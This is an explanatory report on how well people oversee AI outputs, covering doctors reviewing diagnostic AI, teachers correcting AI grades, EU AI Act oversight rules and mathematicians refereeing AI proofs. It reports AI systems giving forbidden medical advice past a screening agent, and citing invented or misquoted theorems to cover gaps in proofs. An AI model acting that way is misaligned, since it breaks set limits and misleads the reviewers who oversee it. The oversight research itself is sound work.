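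The scoring method may make the estimate optimistic. A plan's score combines precision (P), the share of its recommendations that experts consider appropriate, with recall (R), the share of all appropriate actions that it includes. Both measures give more weight to actions with more serious consequences.

score = 2PR / (P + R)

A physician's short plan with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 would score 0.53. Adding all of the AI's suggestions might lower precision to 0.7 but raise recall to 0.7, for a score of 0.70. The longer plan would score higher even though a larger share of its advice is poor. The experts also rated only medical harm, so an expensive but harmless test lowered a plan's score only slightly.

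Some of the omissions may not have been real either. The software that graded the plans often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might provide without including them in the plan. Even so, the transcripts suggest that physicians could have got more from the AI by going through its list item by item and giving a reason for each suggestion they rejected.

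Wu and colleagues also tried having AI systems review other AI systems' plans, which did not always help. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing themselves.

### Whether the AI should answer first

Physicians did not make full use of GPT-4 in a trial in late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports that each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with GPT-4 and conventional resources or with conventional resources only. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. The median score was 74% for physicians with conventional resources only and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Consilium* that in a later trial on patient-care tasks, physicians with GPT-4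 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

One possible reason was that physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a physician. It had to analyse the case itself, list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The trial included 70 physicians and used the same cases as the 2023 trial. Some physicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The others answered first, using conventional resources, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's opinion.

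| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did significantly better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it as a first or a second opinion. The difference between the two uses was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the second opinion to 7.6 points in favour of the first), but the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. However, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient.

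This result weakly supports showing the AI's opinion first. Physicians who have not yet committed to a diagnosis probably follow the AI more readily, and this helps when the AI scores 12 points higher than they do. But following the AI would hurt them in cases it gets wrong. The trial does not show which order is better for catching the AI's errors, which is the main concern in oversight.

In the trial, when physicians answered first and then used the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). The 75% for conventional resources comes from these same physicians' first answers, so part of their improvement could be due to a second look at the case.

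Another drawback of putting the AI second was that physicians pasted their own answers into the chat before it gave its opinion. Everett and colleagues examined a random sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when they were already in the chat, and in 3% when they were not. The AI had instructions to make an independent analysis, but its second opinion apparently repeated part of the physician's, which the physician could easily mistake for confirmation.

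A physician's opinion can make an AI model's diagnosis better or worse. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) presented 61 published hospital cases to AI models in 21 configurations. Each model saw a case alone, with an expert's opinion, or with an opinion that left out the correct diagnosis. The expert's opinion made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to list the correct diagnosis, though some of them may have just copied it. The misleading opinion made them 5.4 points less likely to list it. This drop varied greatly between models and was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

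The misleading opinions also contained harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that raters thought could kill the patient, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure, the models recovered their lost diagnostic accuracy. A simpler safeguard would be for the AI and the physician to each record an opinion before seeing the other's.

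### Generalists and an AI on very hard cases

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with physicians who did not have access to it. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors who approach a diagnosis in different ways. It works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests until it reaches a diagnosis.

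Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) adds that physicians without references correctly diagnosed only 22% of the hard cases.

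The increase from 22% to 36% shows how much the comparison depends on what the physicians are allowed to use. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 generalists in an earlier version of the study scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The physicians in the newer study were also generalists, and Park cites the objection that hospitals would give such cases to specialists or a team. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the AI compares with the doctors who would handle these patients.

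No physician reviewed the AI's diagnoses, so the study has no repair or spoiling rate, but its accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often a generalist reviewer and the AI would each be right when the other was wrong. In every 100 hard cases, the AI is wrong in 17. If the AI and a generalist with references make their mistakes independently, the generalist would have found the right diagnosis in about six of those 17, and would have got about 53 of the AI's 83 correct cases wrong. If the same cases are hard for both, the generalist would know the answer to fewer than six of the 17.

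A generalist who overruled the AI at every disagreement would therefore do far more harm than good. But a reviewer can sometimes spot a mistake without knowing the correct diagnosis. A generalist might notice that a test result does not fit the AI's diagnosis, or that the AI never asked about a drug the patient takes, and send the case to a specialist.

### A physician approves the AI's draft

Google tested a workflow in which a physician had to approve the AI's work before the patient received it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, had actors play patients in 60 scripted cases. An AI system called g-AMIE took each patient's history by text chat but was not allowed to give a diagnosis or any other individual medical advice. It then wrote a note for the physician, with a list of likely diagnoses and a plan, and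 drafted a message to the patient.

Later, an experienced primary care physician read the note and the chat, edited whatever seemed wrong, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. A group of 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants did the AI's job under the same rules. The reviewing physicians did not know whether a person or the AI had written each draft. Independent physicians then rated the results.

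| | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice in the chat | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

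An AI grader scored the leading diagnoses against the script, and the independent physicians' ratings also favoured the AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human groups, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians.

The reviewers' edits made the AI's list of diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 cases and worse in 13. When people had written the drafts, the reviewers improved 12 lists from the early-career physicians and 10 from the other group. Review helped least where the drafts were best, as expected from the break-even rule. Reviewers often shortened the AI's notes, for example by cutting the reasons for its diagnoses. Some of the 13 lower ratings may reflect changes that would not have affected a patient.

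Reviewers also missed problems they should have fixed, even though they had the full chat and were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. The independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the AI's cases, and even less often when people had written the drafts. They usually objected that the reviewer had not edited the note properly. Lack of information was the problem in only 6.7% of the AI's cases.

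Approval took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text. At that rate, a physician could handle about two-thirds more patients. But the time for a full consultation comes from an earlier study. Typing is also slower than talking, so the time saved compared with an ordinary appointment could be smaller. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the AI's drafts than on drafts written by people, probably because the AI wrote more.

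In six of the 60 chats (10%), the independent physicians judged that the AI had given the patient individual medical advice, even though a second AI agent screened every message to prevent this. Those patients would have received the advice before any physician had seen or approved it.

### What simulated patients leave untested

Unlike the MASAI screening trial, none of these studies involved treating real patients. The written cases in the GPT-4 trials included the history, examination and test results, which physicians normally have to gather. A reviewer cannot use a symptom that nobody asked about to correct a diagnosis. g-AMIE did have to question Google's actors, but it covered only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important for each case. Real patients also forget things, contradict themselves and have problems that no script anticipated.

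In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by AI. In some of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Physicians had no reference works in either condition, which probably makes the assistant look more useful than it would be in a clinic. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, whereas approving a finished draft may save physicians time.

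The study also shows why agreement with a wrong AI answer is not always automation bias. The assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Much of the agreement therefore came from mistakes that physicians would have made anyway. The 17-point difference may be an effect of seeing the suggestion, but it was not statistically significant.

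Researchers usually choose difficult cases for such studies. Cusacovich and colleagues did so deliberately, and the cases in the Microsoft study were even harder. Family doctors usually see many more patients with minor complaints. The AI would probably make fewer mistakes with these patients, but reviewers would have to stay alert through long runs of correct drafts, and unnecessary tests would be a bigger concern than missed rare diseases. A session with six or even 20 cases cannot show how carefully a physician would read after reviewing some 200 drafts in a week.

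Simulations also have a known answer for every case, while a clinic may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right. The Microsoft results do not show whether patients would have been better off, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To measure how much physicians add to the AI there, the researchers would need to save the AI's diagnosis before a physician changes it, then follow the patients long enough to learn whose diagnosis was right.

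## Teachers correcting wrong grades from an AI

A physician who approves a wrong diagnosis may not know the right one. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) instead used a grading task in which the right answer was easy to find. They showed each of 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teacher could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. The exercise also came with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

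### The same grade with a different label

Each teacher in the preregistered experiment saw one of four versions at random, all with a proposed grade of 5. In the harsh versions, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient versions, only one was correct, so the work deserved a 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and others read that an AI grading system had. They then gave their own grade.

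In a real school, AI and human grades can differ in their mistakes and in the comments that come with them. If teachers corrected AI grades less often, either difference might be the reason. The experiment used the same exercise, checklist and proposed grade for both groups, and randomly assigned the label each teacher saw. The groups therefore differed, on average, only in who they believed had proposed the grade.

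The experiment measured the effect of believing that an AI, rather than a colleague, had proposed the grade. No group graded without a proposal, so the experiment cannot show how strongly the proposed grade of 5 influenced teachers.

### How much of the error remained

The main outcome is the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

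A teacher who fully corrects the error has a gap of 0, and one who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3. The last column adjusts for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics.

| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
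| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less when they believed an AI had proposed them. Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. Adjusting for chance differences between groups is standard, but here the adjustment accounts for a third of the reported effect.

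A difference of 0.30 would arise if ten more teachers in every 100 left the 5 alone instead of raising it to 8. It would also arise if every teacher who saw the AI label gave a grade 0.30 points lower. The average difference alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

The label made no significant difference for lenient grades, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

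Teachers left much of the error uncorrected whether the grade was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. When the grade was too harsh, they removed 54% of the error with the colleague label and 47% with the AI label. When it was too lenient, they removed 36% and 40%. The paper says teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels. They corrected lenient mistakes less than harsh ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10.

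### Experience, age and confidence with technology

The label's effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but that experiment did not compare advice from AI with advice from humans.

The AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those confident with technology. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes younger, more educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

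That is too strong, because a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another do not prove that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues also warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap. Age seemed to matter when experience did not, which is odd because older teachers usually have more experience. Some of these patterns may be due to chance.

### Trust in a strict AI, or stricter grading?

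Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent. After giving their grade, teachers rated the colleague or AI on ability, intent, comprehension, fairness and responsibility. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect on the gap ran through each of these perceptions:

indirect effect = label's effect on the perception × perception's association with the gap

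For harsh grades, the indirect effect through the AI's perceived ability was 0.218 points, or 73% of the total effect of 0.30 points. The indirect effect through its perceived responsibility was 0.143 points, or 47%. The shares must overlap because they add up to more than 100%. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable.

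This explanation conflicts with another of the paper's results. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and lenient grades, though the difference was smaller for harsh ones. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the indirect effect could be positive only if teachers who thought the grader more able left a smaller gap, but the explanation requires them to have left a larger one.

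Alternatively, the AI label may have made teachers slightly stricter, whether the grade they saw was too harsh or too lenient. If every teacher who saw the label graded 0.2 points lower, their grades would be 0.2 points further from the fair grade of 8 in the harsh case and 0.2 points closer to the fair grade of 2 in the lenient case. Both changes lie within the confidence intervals. They would also produce a difference between the harsh and lenient results like the one Goulas and colleagues found significant in a combined analysis.

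The ratings could reflect general generosity, since teachers who give students high grades may also rate other graders highly. High ratings would then go with a smaller gap when the fair grade is 8 and a larger gap when it is 2, which is the pattern the indirect effects imply. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

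A version of the study with a correct proposed grade would help separate the explanations. If teachers trust the AI more, they should stay closer to its correct grade than to a colleague's. If the AI label makes them stricter, they should give a lower grade than the one proposed.

The experiment also cannot measure how often teachers spoil a correct grade, because every proposed grade was wrong. A registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, is designed to measure this by varying whether the AI's suggestion is right. It also includes a group of teachers who see no suggestion.

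### Warnings and bonuses

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants played doctors who had to decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, half read beforehand that AI systems are not infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations. The results below compare samples with the same 60–40 split between colours:

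| Share of samples misclassified | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice was wrong | 17% | 30% |
| AI's advice was right | 6% | 6% |

On these samples, the warning raised the repair rate but not the spoiling rate. Whether the AI missed the disease or reported it in a healthy patient made no significant difference.

In an earlier experiment with 175 students, those who received no information about the AI's accuracy followed wrong advice most often. Yet they later estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. They apparently noticed that the AI made mistakes but did not use this knowledge when judging individual samples.

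These participants were not experts, and the task lasted about 14 minutes. A warning may lose its effect after someone has read it every day for a year. The warning also helped in a task where people could see the error for themselves, which is often impossible with a diagnosis.

Small bonuses seem to have less effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 pay if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on how many errors they missed or how many correct figures they rejected.

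The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but more effort might not have helped. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Larger or better-designed rewards might still work. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers.

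Beck and colleagues also found that people sceptical of AI were more accurate. The sceptics caught more errors but rejected more correct figures too. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so scepticism helped overall, but it might not help with a mostly accurate AI.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

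- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. AI grading generally counts as high-risk because the Act lists evaluating learning outcomes as a high-risk use, though some narrow tasks are exempt.

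These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the rules for listed uses, such as grading, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, but left the oversight duties unchanged. The rules for other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products, take effect in August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes mainly gave the EU more time.

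### Would Article 14 have helped the teachers?

The teachers already had much of what these articles call for. They were qualified, could choose any grade and had a checklist showing the right one. Even so, between 46% and 64% of the error remained, depending on the version. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because no real student received the grade and teachers had little reason to take great care. Real grading is less clear-cut, which could make teachers more dependent on the AI or more careful.

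The EDPS warns that overseers may lack real authority. In 2020, an algorithm from the exams regulator Ofqual gave about 40% of students in the UK lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Even people with formal authority may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. The teachers in the experiment faced no such risk, so the experiment cannot show how much this fear affects people's decisions.

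Awareness of automation bias is also more specific than general distrust of AI. The teachers averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5 when asked whether they would let AI grade. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said this distrust had not made them more vigilant. She told Monash Business School that people need to learn how and when their own judgment is likely to fail, and her team is developing such training for teachers. The tissue-sample experiment suggests that a simple warning just before the task can also help, at least briefly. But training that removed only the extra trust in AI would have little effect on the total error, because the gap for harsh grades was already 1.38 when the grades were labeled as a colleague's.

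Article 14 mentions the danger of relying too much on AI but not the danger of rejecting correct output. In the studies of lung pathologists and skin specialists, experts lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones. Training aimed only at automation bias could make this worse. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, but Article 14 sets no minimum rate for correcting wrong answers and no maximum rate for replacing right answers with wrong ones. A school that wanted to meet the EDPS's standard would have to test its teachers on a mix of right and wrong AI grades.

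The EDPS also recommends that systems show how confident they are and explain their decisions, but this may make human oversight worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked claims that an AI was unsure about. They relied on the AI too much when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The equivalent in grading would be to show teachers the relevant passages of a student's work and let them choose a grade before seeing the AI's.

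## Mathematicians checking AI proofs

A mathematician can check a proof by confirming that every step follows from earlier steps or from known results, much as the Greek teachers could find the fair grade by counting correct answers on a checklist. But checking takes a lot of work, because one false step could be anywhere in ten dense pages, and AI systems now write such pages for a few dollars.

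### February: ten problems and no referees

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published, so that no system can look up the answer. The first batch, in February 2026, consisted of ten lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. Anyone could post proofs for a week, and the organisers did not formally grade them.

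OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, reports that the company first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind because of commentary from the organisers and other mathematicians. It still thought at least five of the other proofs had a high chance of being correct. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google's system appeared to solve six problems, although experts did not all agree about one of those proofs.

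According to the same article, the proofs were hard to check because some cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, and others had a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the proofs contained mistakes that no person who understood the vocabulary would make. Referees can often read the easy parts of a human paper quickly once they see that the author knows the field, but an AI's command of the vocabulary is much weaker evidence of competence.

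The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, the Harvard Mathematics Department reports, and decided to recruit referees for the next batch.

### June: thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard to referee them, with two or three assigned to each solution. They knew the solutions only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Editors then turned the referees' recommendations into a single verdict:

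| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

The top two verdicts counted as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions were to ask whether a mathematician in the field could make the correction so reliably that nobody would need to review it. A correct proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", even if it was badly written or had poor citations. That rule mattered for problem 2, where three systems adapted a published proof by the mathematician who had set the problem. One of them followed parts of it line by line, down to the labels, without citing it.

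The editors' summaries describe few disagreements over verdicts. One referee found a solution to problem 1 flawless and another asked for minor revisions. The referees of a solution to problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The proof depended on a supposed fact from the literature, but one citation for it covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees agreed about this gap but disagreed about how much of the proof was worth saving. They thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a way to prove it.

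Neither of these disagreements was between a pass and a fail, whereas the two NeurIPS committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of papers. The mathematicians had an easier question because the organisers told them to give most weight to correctness, while a conference committee also has to decide how interesting a paper is. The problem's author had already solved it, and at least some referees compared the AI's work with that solution, which referees of a proof of an open problem cannot do. The mathematicians could also ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

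The AI's share of the bill varied enormously:

| System | Solutions that passed | Cost of producing all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil, UCLA Moonshot and Momus are harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls AI models many times and checks the work along the way. The Momus team reported that technical faults had disrupted its run.

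These figures don't include the referees' time. If all 30 referees worked for the full two days of the meeting, they spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half on each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a solution for about $12, so even at a modest daily wage, judging its proofs cost far more than generating them.

### Careful on easy steps, vague on hard ones

The referees noticed that AI solutions often covered the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but the hardest step only briefly, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". One solution to problem 8 was clear until its most crucial step, which consisted of a vague paragraph and citations to important works unrelated to the claim.

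Other solutions filled the gap with an invented or misquoted source. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. For problem 5, the same system cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, with possible exceptions on a set of measure zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The editors thought a non-specialist would have trouble finding the error.

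An AI proof can be careful in every step but one, so checking a random sample of steps to save time is unreliable. If one step in a 50-step proof has a gap, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 20% chance of picking that step and will otherwise see only careful work. It is better to start with the step expected to be hardest and look up every source cited there, though it takes a specialist to identify that step.

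Some of the specialists clearly had the knowledge to do this. All three referees spotted the invented theorem in problem 4, but the skin specialists usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. The comparison is loose because the mathematicians had far more time per answer and were there only to find faults.

### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

In the third batch, a wrong proof could score below zero. First Proof (2026) explains that the organisers wanted to give AI systems a reason to submit nothing rather than something incorrect. Without a penalty, a system loses nothing by submitting a bad proof, and a referee loses hours reading it. Suppose that a right proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A proof with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

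p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so submitting it pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. A heavier penalty would raise that threshold.

About 30 referees again graded anonymous solutions to ten problems, this time from five systems. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. Leaving aside faults in writing and citation, at least one system solved each problem correctly.

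Referees still received wrong proofs despite the penalty for submitting them. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten problems but solved only seven, and every solution from the Kimi K3 system contained major errors. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, a system from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered. A penalty helps only if a system can tell its bad proofs from its good ones and its designers have made it withhold the bad ones.

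The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so they could mark a proof as badly written without marking it as wrong. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, which used the same model along with others, had seven solutions with adequate citations, but a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Bad writing makes oversight harder even when the mathematics is right. One June referee accepted a proof as technically flawless but warned that its tangled arguments made it hard to check line by line.

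### Reviewers make mistakes too

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviewer reports on these solutions. One early report alleged an error in a proof about quantum games. A condition in the proof concerned the probability of failure, which the manuscript wrote as the symbol for success with a bar over it. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers read the condition as being about success.

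The reviewers' objection was mathematically sound, but it applied to an altered version of the formula, and could even have supported a counterexample to that version. They withdrew it after looking at the typeset manuscript. If nobody had looked, the review would have spoiled a correct answer. Sienicki and Sienicki contributed to the mistaken report, so they are not independent judges of the reviews, but their admission of error is fairly credible evidence.

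Two reviewers of another of the ten results disagreed about how much work it needed, though neither had confirmed an error. One recommended minor revisions, and the other wanted major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki call the verification incomplete rather than averaging the two recommendations. This is the right description, because an average would hide the second reviewer's report that some steps could not yet be checked.

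The audit found no surviving confirmed error in the main theorems of the ten results. However, three results had only one report each, and several reports accepted difficult steps without rederiving them. Later research gives some results better support. One of OpenAI's theorems states that a certain problem is hard to solve even approximately, and another researcher soon announced a stronger version. If the stronger theorem is correct and uses the same definitions, it implies OpenAI's theorem, whether or not anyone has read OpenAI's proof closely.

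Reviewers also overlook real mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision. In another case, OSVerify found an error in a number theory draft after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found none.

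Liu helped develop the tool, and developers tend to write up their successes, so benchmark results give a more balanced picture. OSVerify used a deliberately weak AI model to judge 59 wrong and 35 right solutions to First Proof problems. The best version rejected 62% of the wrong solutions and no more than 5% of the right ones. At those rates, a filter given 50 right and 50 wrong proofs would pass about 48 right ones and 19 wrong ones. A stronger model would probably do better, but a mathematician checking the proofs that passed would still have errors to find.

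Checkers sometimes disagree because they count different things as errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial error in an olympiad solution. In a First Proof solution, it treats the same gap as minor if the text states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has verified a reason why the route fails. The June referees had a stricter rule, since they could call a gap minor only if they would trust someone else to fill it unsupervised. A proof with a plausible but unproved lemma could therefore pass one check and fail another, even if neither reviewer misread it.

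Checking has to keep pace with the supply of AI proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired within days, which they consider normal for work at the frontier. Refereeing one proof for each problem would take more than 550 working days at the June rate of a day and a half per solution.

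### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. In Lean, the most widely used such language for new mathematics, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what the proof has already established. The kernel rejects a proof that replaces its hardest step with a remark about "standard arguments". Lean lets an author mark a gap with a placeholder and continue, but it keeps track of these placeholders, so a reviewer can easily check whether any remain.

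A proof assistant's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026). *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) calls a possible mismatch between the two a semantic gap.

A small slip in a formal statement can change what is being proved. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about every even number greater than 2, but types "less than 2 and greater than 0" by mistake. No even number fits that description, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of the mistyped statement. Real slips are harder to see. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, look for statements that cover the wrong set of objects,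 add an assumption, omit a case or weaken the conclusion.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well this division of labour can work. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. According to Liu, it came with a short explanatory note and about 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, a referee would need about 12 years of full-time work to read them.

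The Lean and Mathlib organisations, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof the next day. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that within that day dozens of people rebuilt it on their own machines and several independently written checkers accepted it. Using different checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) repeated the verification on a different type of processor, which also guards against some hardware and software faults.

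The organisations certified the statement as well as the proof. They could do this in a day because the Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state and depends on a few standard definitions. Experts had to read perhaps a page very carefully, and the computer could check the 17 million lines of proof.

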